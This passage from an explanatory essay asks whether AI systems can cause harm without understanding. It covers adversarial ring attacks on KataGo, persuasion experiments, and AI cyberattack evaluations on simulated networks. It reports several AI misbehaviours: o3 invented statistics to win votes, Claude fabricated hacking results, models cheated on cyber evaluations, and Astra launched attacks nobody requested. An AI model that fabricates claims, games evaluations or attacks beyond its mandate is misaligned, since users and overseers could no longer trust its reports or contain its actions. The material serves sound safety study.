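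The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More calculation helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take a high-end home computer over an hour each time. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games, learned its strategy and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

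KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attack almost stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, looked for something more durable. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had had over twice as much of this extra training. They also put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and KataGo trained against it. Finally, they built a new Go program on a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the older design was to blame. Newly trained attackers beat all of them:

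| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same nine rounds, against an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The separately trained attacker, for example, won only 4% of its games once the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack takes little compute compared with the attack itself, but the protection did not carry over to new attacks. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring trick, which look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned a collection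 of particular rings without learning the general fact about rings that amateurs pick up easily. This is a failure of functional understanding, although the program has plenty of it in other parts of the game.

The result only partly supports the hope that a lack of understanding will keep AI harmless. KataGo came out in 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses before they did. A program can therefore miss something that an amateur would see and still beat everyone who does not know its weaknesses. The researchers also had advantages that the victims of a real attack might lack. They had a copy of the program to practise on, and they used about 14% as much computing power for the attacker as KataGo's developers had used to train KataGo.

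But once people know about a gap, they can exploit it repeatedly. KataGo does not learn between games, so the trick works until its developer retrains it, much as the worm kept using the same flaws until somebody repaired them. Techniques practiced against one system can also work against others. The expert beat a KataGo bot that had no connection with the team, and other people have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs. Such gaps help people who are playing against a program, but they can also help criminals get past a program used for defense, such as one that screens payments for fraud.

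## Can an AI persuade people without understanding them?

A Go program only has to model a board. Persuasion seems to require more, because people's beliefs and wishes are hidden. If it requires a good understanding of other minds, and AI systems lack that understanding, they should be poor at fraud, propaganda and manipulation. Recent experiments bear on both premises.

### Predicting what people think, and changing it

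Theory of mind is the ability to make sense of what people do in terms of what they believe and want. In the classic test, a child hears a story in which Sally puts her marble in a basket and goes out, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. A child who answers "the basket" seems to understand that Sally has a false belief.

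LLMs can pass written versions of this test, though small changes to the story have often made them fail. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, argue that such tests leave out much of what theory of mind is for. A test-taker can answer correctly by applying the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", without understanding that a belief causes the search. The test-taker also never interacts with Sally and only has to predict what she will do, whereas people often want to change what somebody thinks.

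Planning theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person knows and wants, and to plan how to change it. Someone trying to persuade a friend to go vegan might first find out whether the friend cares most about animals, the climate or time spent cooking, and then choose an argument to match. A false-belief story about Sally doesn't test this ability, because the story supplies all the relevant facts about her and the reader can't change what she believes.

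### A game in which telling everything loses

Moore and colleagues built a game called MindGames to test the planning kind. A persuader and a target chat about three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose one particular proposal. The target knows five of them and has its own likes and dislikes. At first it prefers a different proposal from the persuader's, and if it learned all nine facts it would switch to the third. To win, the persuader has to disclose two of the four missing facts and withhold the other two.

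In one game the proposals concern AI policy. The target likes safety, fast development and public trust. The persuader wants proposal A, and the target starts out preferring C. The target does not know that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety, or that B both speeds up development and raises public trust. Count one point for each effect the target likes and take one away for each effect it dislikes. The rules of the game then imply that C starts one point ahead of the other two:

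| What the target has learned | A | B | C | It chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development, and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

One fact is not enough. If the target learns only that A speeds up development, A ties with C, and the automated target the researchers first used keeps its earlier choice in a tie.

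That target was a simple bot that answered truthfully when asked what it knew or liked but volunteered nothing. It believed every fact it received and ignored everything else, including flattery and rhetoric. In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader could see the bot's knowledge and values, so one well-chosen message could win. In the "hidden" version, the persuader had to ask about them, notice when it had learned enough, and then decide what to disclose.

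Blurting out facts at random rarely works. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. For a persuader who picks n facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

P(n) = (7/9)<sup>n</sup> × [1 − 2(6/7)<sup>n</sup> + (5/7)<sup>n</sup>].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts. The bracket is the chance that n picks from the other seven facts include both necessary ones. The product is highest at n = 6, where it is about 7.5%.

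The same team, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, gave the game to o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and had trained to reason at length before answering. They compared it with 124 people from the earlier study, with about 200 games for each kind of persuader in each version. In the revealed version o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%. In the hidden version o3 won only 6%, no better than chance, while people won 29%. (The human average hides a wide spread, since some people lost every game and a few won them all.)

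The transcripts show where o3 went wrong. In an average hidden game, people asked 6.1 questions about what the bot knew or liked and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. In one game that it lost, o3 opened by praising proposal A for faster progress and greater public trust, both of which the bot disliked. After learning this, o3 claimed that A's effect on safety was a "10-point swing" and should outweigh the rest. It had made the number up, and the claim had no effect on the bot, which counted only whether each thing went up or down.

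### What o3 was missing

Moore and colleagues suggest that people and o3 have different styles of theory of mind. People can treat beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, so they notice when they don't know enough about someone and try to find out more. A model may instead have learned to associate situations with behaviours. Those associations are enough when the model is given the target's preferences, but they give it no reason to ask about preferences it hasn't been given.

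The researchers acknowledge that the scores do not prove this. o3 may have trouble with any plan of several steps, or with keeping track of who knows what. It may also cope badly with a partner as unhelpful as the bot, since the human conversation in its training data is mostly cooperative. Another model, GPT-4o, had to decide whether each incoming message contained a fact or a question. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater thought disclosed something.

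In the 2025 experiments, o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, won 78% of revealed games but only about a fifth of hidden ones. Moore and colleagues traced most of its failures to not asking the bot what it knew and wanted. Hinting that it might want to ask did not help much. It won 60% of hidden games when its instructions included a transcript of one successful game, and 80%, about the same as in revealed games, when it had to choose on every turn between asking and disclosing.

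Each of those figures comes from only 20 games, but the gains are too large to dismiss. They suggest that o1-preview could use information about the bot's mind and failed because it did not seek it out. A person who never thinks to ask what others want lacks an important part of understanding other minds, but that is a smaller deficit than having no model of them at all, and a page of instructions largely made up for it.

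### People are easier to persuade than the bot

The bot is a good test of planning, but it doesn't act much like a person. In their second experiment, Moore and colleagues replaced it with people, gave them a list of likes and dislikes to adopt, and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit the list. In the third, the people being persuaded relied on their own opinions, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often each kind of persuader won.

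| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When values were hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders was small enough to be chance in both experiments with human targets. But o3's own score rose from 6% against the bot to 51% against people with assigned values, even though it asked those people fewer questions. It asked them an average of 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted, less than a tenth as many as it had asked the bot.

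The researchers then worked out what the bot would have chosen if it had received the same messages as the human targets. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time, so it mostly persuaded people by some means other than carefully selecting facts. The same was true of the human persuaders, whose messages would also have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. People who were able to take another mind into account when planning mostly didn't do so when talking to a person.

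Human targets helped the persuaders a lot by volunteering what they knew and cared about. This made the hidden game more like the revealed one, where o3 had always done well. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because if persuaders had used that information to choose the right facts, those facts would have convinced the bot too. Moore and colleagues think persuaders also changed what their targets cared about or exploited errors in their reasoning.

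In some transcripts, o3 also invented details. The games specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower things such as animal welfare or the health of the sea. In a game about school lunches, o3 told the target that a wider menu would mean 15–20% food waste. In one about ocean energy, it said that 2% of the project's revenue would go towards restoring kelp and coral. Both targets chose o3's proposal. Making up a plausible statistic requires no knowledge of the listener.

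The second experiment shows that o3 can win agreement without planning theory of mind, but not that it can get people to act against their own interests. In 61% of games, the targets chose the same proposal as the bot would have. In another 20% their choice was different but just as good by their assigned values, and in 19% it was better. Some games had a proposal that suited both players, and people seem to have been happy to do the persuader a favour when they lost nothing by it.

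The researchers also had to discard every game in which the target's first choice, before any conversation, was not the best one by the target's own values. This removed 182 of 366 completed games from the second experiment and 224 of 370 from the third, so the 94% in the table comes from 18 games. When they included the discarded games, o3 still beat human persuaders in the revealed version of both experiments, but the difference between o3's hidden and revealed scores in the third experiment was no longer significant.

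### Champion debaters against a faster writer

The MindGames experiments with human targets were small, and o3 was the only model in them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a much larger set of experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 human targets. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the statement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

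The researchers gave the human side a good chance. They held a four-round tournament to find the most persuasive of 1,154 online workers. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the contest's issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The human side also included canvassers, and the best persuaders across the three groups could win up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

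| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 3 hours of live practice | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 4.1 |

The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how well each of their old conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. The last row of the table compares the coached debaters only with the AI conversations in their own experiment, where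 they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and even the best fell four points short of the AI average.

A typical AI reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI's replies to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

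### Why volume might replace knowledge of the listener

Most obviously, the slower AI gave less information, making about 12 checkable factual claims in a conversation compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well it had understood them fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

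The researchers do not know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They also mention that more claims might raise the chance of hitting the argument a particular listener cares about. If so, making many claims partly substitutes for understanding the listener. A canvasser with time for three arguments has to guess which three will matter to the person in front of him, whereas a system that can deliver 37 has much less need to guess.

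This does not show that the AI has no model of its listener. Unlike MindGames, the experiment didn't vary what the AI could know about the person, so it couldn't detect whether that knowledge made a difference. The 55-word limit also left less room for both tailoring a message and including facts. And when the AI was restricted to the length and pace of elite debaters, who have a theory of mind, it matched them. Either it understood its listeners well enough to keep up with the debaters, or understanding the listener matters little in a short typed argument with a stranger.

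MindGames offers little support for the idea that volume persuades people. In its second experiment, once Moore and colleagues controlled for who was writing, longer messages were associated with less success, and the number of facts made no clear difference. This is weak evidence, because there were only 184 games, and the games contained only nine facts, so nobody could draw dozens of arguments from the materials provided. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the same mechanism explains both sets of results.

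Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that listeners' sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong. A system that cannot tell whether its own arguments are sound can therefore still persuade people with them. This competence without comprehension could do harm, since a person who wants to spread a falsehood can supply the aim and have the model write the arguments.

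### From opinions to money

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and had them compete with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

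The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants still rated it above the canvassers for empathy as well as argument. These ratings reflect how people felt about the conversation and are not evidence of what the model represented about them.

Giving up part of an unexpected pound is also a much smaller decision than changing a vote or handing over savings. The canvassers typed to strangers and could not paste in prepared text, so the results may not apply to conversations on a doorstep or with a friend.

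The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers made a new offer of £1 to people from the donation study, they detected no effect from either kind of persuader. One conversation with an AI therefore has little lasting effect, but many people talk to chatbots every week, and these experiments did not measure the effect of repeated persuasion.

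### Arranging what somebody will believe

o3's failure in the hidden game might suggest that language models cannot plan around other minds at all. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, give a reason to doubt that. They turned the Sally story inside out. The model receives a list of things that characters should end up believing, and it has to bring them about by moving people and objects between rooms, without telling anybody anything.

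For example, the goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. One solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. She doesn't see the laptop being moved, so she still believes it is in the break room. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals, or involve beliefs about beliefs, such as making one person wrong about what another thinks.

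GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, completed about 80% of 600 tasks, including 350 of the 440 (80%) that involved a false belief. People recruited online, who had first passed two practice tasks, completed about 55% of the false-belief tasks. The other models did worse than people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 48%, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 34%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completed none.

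Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions, which allows a direct comparison between answering and planning. On the false-belief tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly for 84% of the stories, but it could bring about the same beliefs only 34% of the time. Testing it only on stories would have greatly overestimated its ability to plan. GPT-5 did about equally well at answering and planning, but not on the same tasks. In 74 cases it created the right beliefs and then got a question about the equivalent story wrong, which a person would not usually do.

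This is one sign that GPT-5 may not have the kind of general ability that people have. Another is that changing the setting of the same problem, for example from a hotel to a wedding reception, affected GPT-5's success more than people's. Slater and colleagues accept that it may have used shortcuts, but it still produced multi-step plans that depended on who had seen what, and did so more reliably than the people in the study.

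The result is consistent with the MindGames experiments, because Slater's tasks don't require the model to find out what anybody thinks, which was the hardest part for o3. Slater's characters go wherever the model sends them, notice everything that happens in the room, and have no wishes of their own, so the model can work out what they think from the moves it has made. In this respect the tasks are closer to the revealed version of MindGames, where o3 beat people by 43 percentage points.

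### Which listeners a persuader has to understand

Fluent argument and a large supply of claims are enough to persuade better than professionals when the listener is a stranger willing to read for fifteen minutes. A persuader needs planning theory of mind when these tools are unavailable or backfire. The MindGames bot creates several such conditions: it reveals information only when asked, it cannot be charmed, and a persuader who tells it too much loses the game.

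Some people are more like the bot than like a survey participant. A bank employee deciding whether to approve a large transfer may volunteer nothing and may become suspicious if she is told too much. An auditor checking whether an AI system has misbehaved should be even harder to persuade, because he has reason to distrust whatever the system tells him. Moore and colleagues predict that people will outperform models like o3 when listeners think carefully about what they hear. They have not tested this, and the larger study provides slight evidence against it. Psychologists expect opinions adopted without much thought to fade sooner, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as that of human persuaders.

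It would also be unwise to rely on the 6% score, which belongs to a model from April 2025. A few months later, GPT-5 was planning around false beliefs better than most of its human competitors. Testing whether newer models have also learned to ask questions before they argue would require the hidden version of the game, because GPT-5's success with obedient characters and the contests with debaters don't measure this. A fraudster wouldn't have to wait for models to learn it, though, since giving o1-preview the transcript of a single successful game was enough to triple its score.

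## Can an AI break into computer systems without understanding them?

Computers give an attacker clearer feedback than people give a persuader, who often cannot tell whether an argument has worked. A password either opens an account or doesn't. Attackers can also retry more easily, because a program that rejects one bad input will often process the next one in the same way, while a listener who catches a lie may stop listening. An AI system might therefore break into computers mainly through persistence, with little understanding of how they work. Persistence explains a good deal of what AI systems have achieved against weakly defended networks, but much less of the results of tests from late 2026 in which models found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted for them.

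### Why persistence goes a long way

A combination lock with 32 dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10<sup>32</sup> possible combinations. A thief who learns only whether the whole combination is right might have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can solve one dial at a time without knowing how locks work. This takes at most 320 tries, because the ten possibilities for each dial are added instead of multiplied. Natural selection, Dennett's original example of competence without comprehension, is powerful for a similar reason. It keeps each small improvement and builds on it.

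Computer networks provide some of this feedback, since an attacker who gets into one machine can see that it worked and start the next step from there. Many of the weaknesses are also familiar. In November 2026, Richard Horne, who runs the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for far too long, which attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale. He did not think AI had led to new kinds of attack.

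Real attacks seem to fit this description. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses were not new and the tools did nothing that ordinary attackers could not already do. A model that has read many descriptions of a common programming mistake may recognise another instance of it with little understanding of what the program is for.

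### What retries do to a long chain

Breaking into a company's network usually takes many steps. Suppose an attack needs 32 of them, and a system succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If it gets only one try at each step, its chance of finishing is 0.9<sup>32</sup>, or about 3%. People often conclude from calculations like this that unreliable systems cannot carry out long plans.

Suppose the system detects when a step fails and can try it up to three times. It gets stuck at a step only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or one in a thousand. Its chance of finishing is then 0.999<sup>32</sup>, or about 97%, although it is no better at any single try. Even a system that succeeds on only half its tries would finish about 97% of its runs with up to ten tries per step, compared with about one run in four billion with a single try per step.

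These figures assume that the tries are independent, that the system can detect when it has failed, and that a failed try does no harm. Tries are not independent when the system lacks an idea it needs, because it will keep failing for the same reason. If there are 5% of steps the system cannot do, no number of retries will raise its chance of finishing above 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or about 19%.

A failed try does do harm if it alerts a defender who then shuts the attacker out. Let a be the chance that any one failed try ends the attack in this way. The chance of getting through a step within three tries is then

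0.9 × [1 + 0.1(1 − a) + 0.01(1 − a)<sup>2</sup>],

and raising this to the 32nd power gives the chance of finishing:

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Runs that finish |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 25% | 41% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 3% |

A defender can make a large difference without catching every mistake, but the attacker can also move on to another target. Even if every mistake ended the attack, an attacker who tried 100 equally vulnerable organisations could expect to break into about three of them. A clumsy system that is cheap and fast can therefore be dangerous to the public as a whole, even when any one organisation would probably be safe from it.

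### Attacks on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures these skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. One range, called "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a company. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model starts without login details and has to reach a protected database in a network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

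In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10.

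Doubling the number of completed attacks may have taken only a small improvement in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would finish 30% of its runs by getting through each step about 96.3% of the time, with retries included. To finish 60% it would need about 98.4%. (Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the steps surely differ in difficulty.)

The models did better when AISI let them use more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. In a separate set of shorter tests, AISI capped the models at 2.5 million tokens. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, each of which AISI estimated would take an expert at least eight hours. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every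 attempt too. Extra tokens allow more retries, but they also allow more reading and reasoning, so we can't tell from this improvement which of them the models needed.

Long attempts are also fairly cheap. According to AISI figures reported in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token run on a range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and it got about as far as Opus 4.5 in the 32-step attack. A model that finishes three runs in ten on average has about a 97% chance of finishing at least one of ten runs, if the runs are independent and nobody reacts to the failures.

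AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. By April, no model had finished it. Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial equipment. In May, the newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Neither range had active defenders, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The ranges therefore resemble the top row of the table, where failure has no consequences. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

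### False reports of success

A system can retry a failed step only if it notices the failure. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which its Claude model did most of the hacking and people stepped in at a few important decisions. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers reportedly got into a few of about thirty targets. But Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

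This is good evidence that the model's functional understanding was patchy, because understanding an operation includes knowing which parts of it have worked. It also undermines the retry calculation, because a system that mistakes a failure for a success will base its next steps on a result it never got. If it never goes back to check, the mistake ends the attack just as an alert defender would, and the same table applies. A model that missed one failure in four would finish 41% of its runs instead of 97%.

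The campaign was still harmful despite the invented results. Invented login details fail as soon as somebody tries them, so they mostly waste time. Mistakes are harder to catch when there is no such test, as when a model wrongly reports that a stolen document is important. The people running the campaign could check the model's claims and decide what to do next, so the model had to understand less.

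Anthropic was describing the misuse of its own product, and the model involved is now old, so later models may not make the same mistakes at the same rate. Models can also score well on tests without doing the task properly. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber skills. A high score is therefore better evidence of competence when somebody has also checked how the model got it.

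### Targets with no planted weakness

The builders of "The Last Ones" put a route through the network for the model to find, but real software may not have one. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, had models attack current software and hardware with no planted weakness or prepared route. It gave each model a goal that testers could verify had been met, and compared GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

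| Difficulty that Irregular predicted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. A person who could solve the hard challenges would presumably find most of the easy ones simple. Irregular evidently predicted poorly which challenges would be difficult for these models.

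Some challenges could be solved with a known weakness, so the percentages do not measure discovery alone. But Astra also found several new weaknesses, including one in a widely used database system and one in an up-to-date mobile device. For the mobile device, it tried its method on its own data before using it on the target. Irregular, which carried out the evaluation with OpenAI, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

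AISI's hardest range, "Zero Energy", tests whether a model can find its own way through a whole network. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no planted route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

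The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the older model's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

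The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended, though still no login details. One of the network's usual protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. However, AISI considers the result a minimum estimate because bigger budgets or human guidance might have improved it.

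Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. Peter Haigh, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, warned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Evading a team may be harder than breaking in. In Irregular's separate evasion tests, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting weaknesses. A 15-hour attack also gives a security team a long time to notice something. Haigh still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

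### Does success on unfamiliar software show understanding?

Zero Energy looks like a good test of functional understanding, because the models had never seen the network before and had no series of steps to follow. They had to work out what would count as progress. AISI says they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An experiment is useful only to someone who can predict how the result will differ if the hypothesis is wrong, and a system that can make such predictions about a network has at least a partial world model of it.

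GPT-5.6 Sol's results support the same conclusion. On average it nearly completed the 32-step attack with the planted route, so it could already persist through a long operation. But it never solved Zero Energy, which had no prepared route to follow, so persistence alone was apparently not enough.

A sceptic can answer that going from never succeeding to always succeeding doesn't require a new kind of ability. In the 32-step example, the share of runs that finish rises from 3% to 97% when the chance of getting stuck at a step falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. The Astra models might have been doing the same sort of thing as Sol, only more reliably. New software also contains many old patterns, so a previously unreported weakness may be a familiar mistake in a new place. A search that uses little compute and checks its own results could find it without much insight. Even the written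 hypotheses might be imitations of how human researchers describe their work.

These are fair objections to the claim that the models understand networks as experts do, but weaker objections to the claim that they have functional understanding. Functional understanding comes in degrees, and its definition does not specify how a system must acquire it. Human experts also rely heavily on familiar patterns. If a model repeatedly finds its way through a network it has never seen, tests its guesses and changes course when they are wrong, it has some functional understanding of computer networks. The model may do this by pattern-matching, but that gives defenders no reason to feel safer.

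It is much less clear how far the models' understanding extends. They may have blind spots, as KataGo does with rings of stones. Testers could look for these by building networks in which a familiar sign of weakness doesn't point to a real one, then checking whether the models notice. Ordinary success rates will not reveal such gaps, because they come from targets where the familiar signs are mostly reliable.

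OpenAI's definition of danger includes something close to functional understanding, though it does not use the term. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a model can reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber attacks in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A system could exploit old weaknesses in thousands of neglected computers with very little understanding, but the second condition seems to require an accurate model of the target.

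That model doesn't have to include anything outside the computers. A system can take control of a hospital's network without representing what will happen to the patients, and its skill does not show whether it can tell which systems it has permission to attack. In simulations, Astra also carried out attacks that nobody had asked for, and other agents attacked real organisations during tests in 2026. A human attacker can supply some of the missing understanding by choosing the target and judging what the stolen files are worth. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help such a person. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to have similar skills during 2027.

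## How accurate a model of the world does a long plan need?

To design useful experiments on an unfamiliar network, the GPT-6 Astra models almost certainly had to predict, at least roughly, how it would respond. Rough predictions may be enough to choose the next command, but a plan of a hundred steps seems to need better ones, because an early wrong guess can make all the later steps fail. Sceptics rely on this point when they argue that a system without functional understanding cannot carry out a catastrophe.

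Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) quantified this idea in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of long goals must have a world model, and that the model must be more accurate when the goals are longer. This confirms the sceptics' view that long plans need a model, but it also means that any system competent at many long goals has such a model, however it was built.

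### States, actions and goals

Suppose an agent looks after a server that has two possible states, running and down. The agent can restart the server or wait. A transition probability is the chance that a particular action in one state leads to a particular next state. If restarting the server when it is down works seven times in ten, the transition probability from "down" to "running" under "restart" is 0.7. Theorists often define a world model strictly, as a set of estimates of these probabilities. A model of this server needs eight estimates, one for each combination of state, action and next state.

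A goal can be a chain of subgoals that the agent has to reach in order, such as bringing the server up, taking it down for maintenance and bringing it up again. A goal can also allow alternatives. In Richens and colleagues' example, a robot can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest chain, so the server goal has a depth of three.

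The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible agent in the same environment. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 90% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 72% of the time, which is 80% of 90%. An agent can therefore have a low δ and still fail often, if the goal is so hard that no agent could do much better.

The theorem covers an agent that stays within failure rate δ on every goal up to depth n, where n is more than 1. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability, and the error in each estimate is at most

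√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the bottom of the fraction is 100 × 0.8 = 80. For an event with a true probability of 0.5, the top is 0.5 and the error is at most about 0.08, so the agent might treat an even chance as 42% or 58%. For an event with a true probability of 0.01, the error is at most about 0.016.

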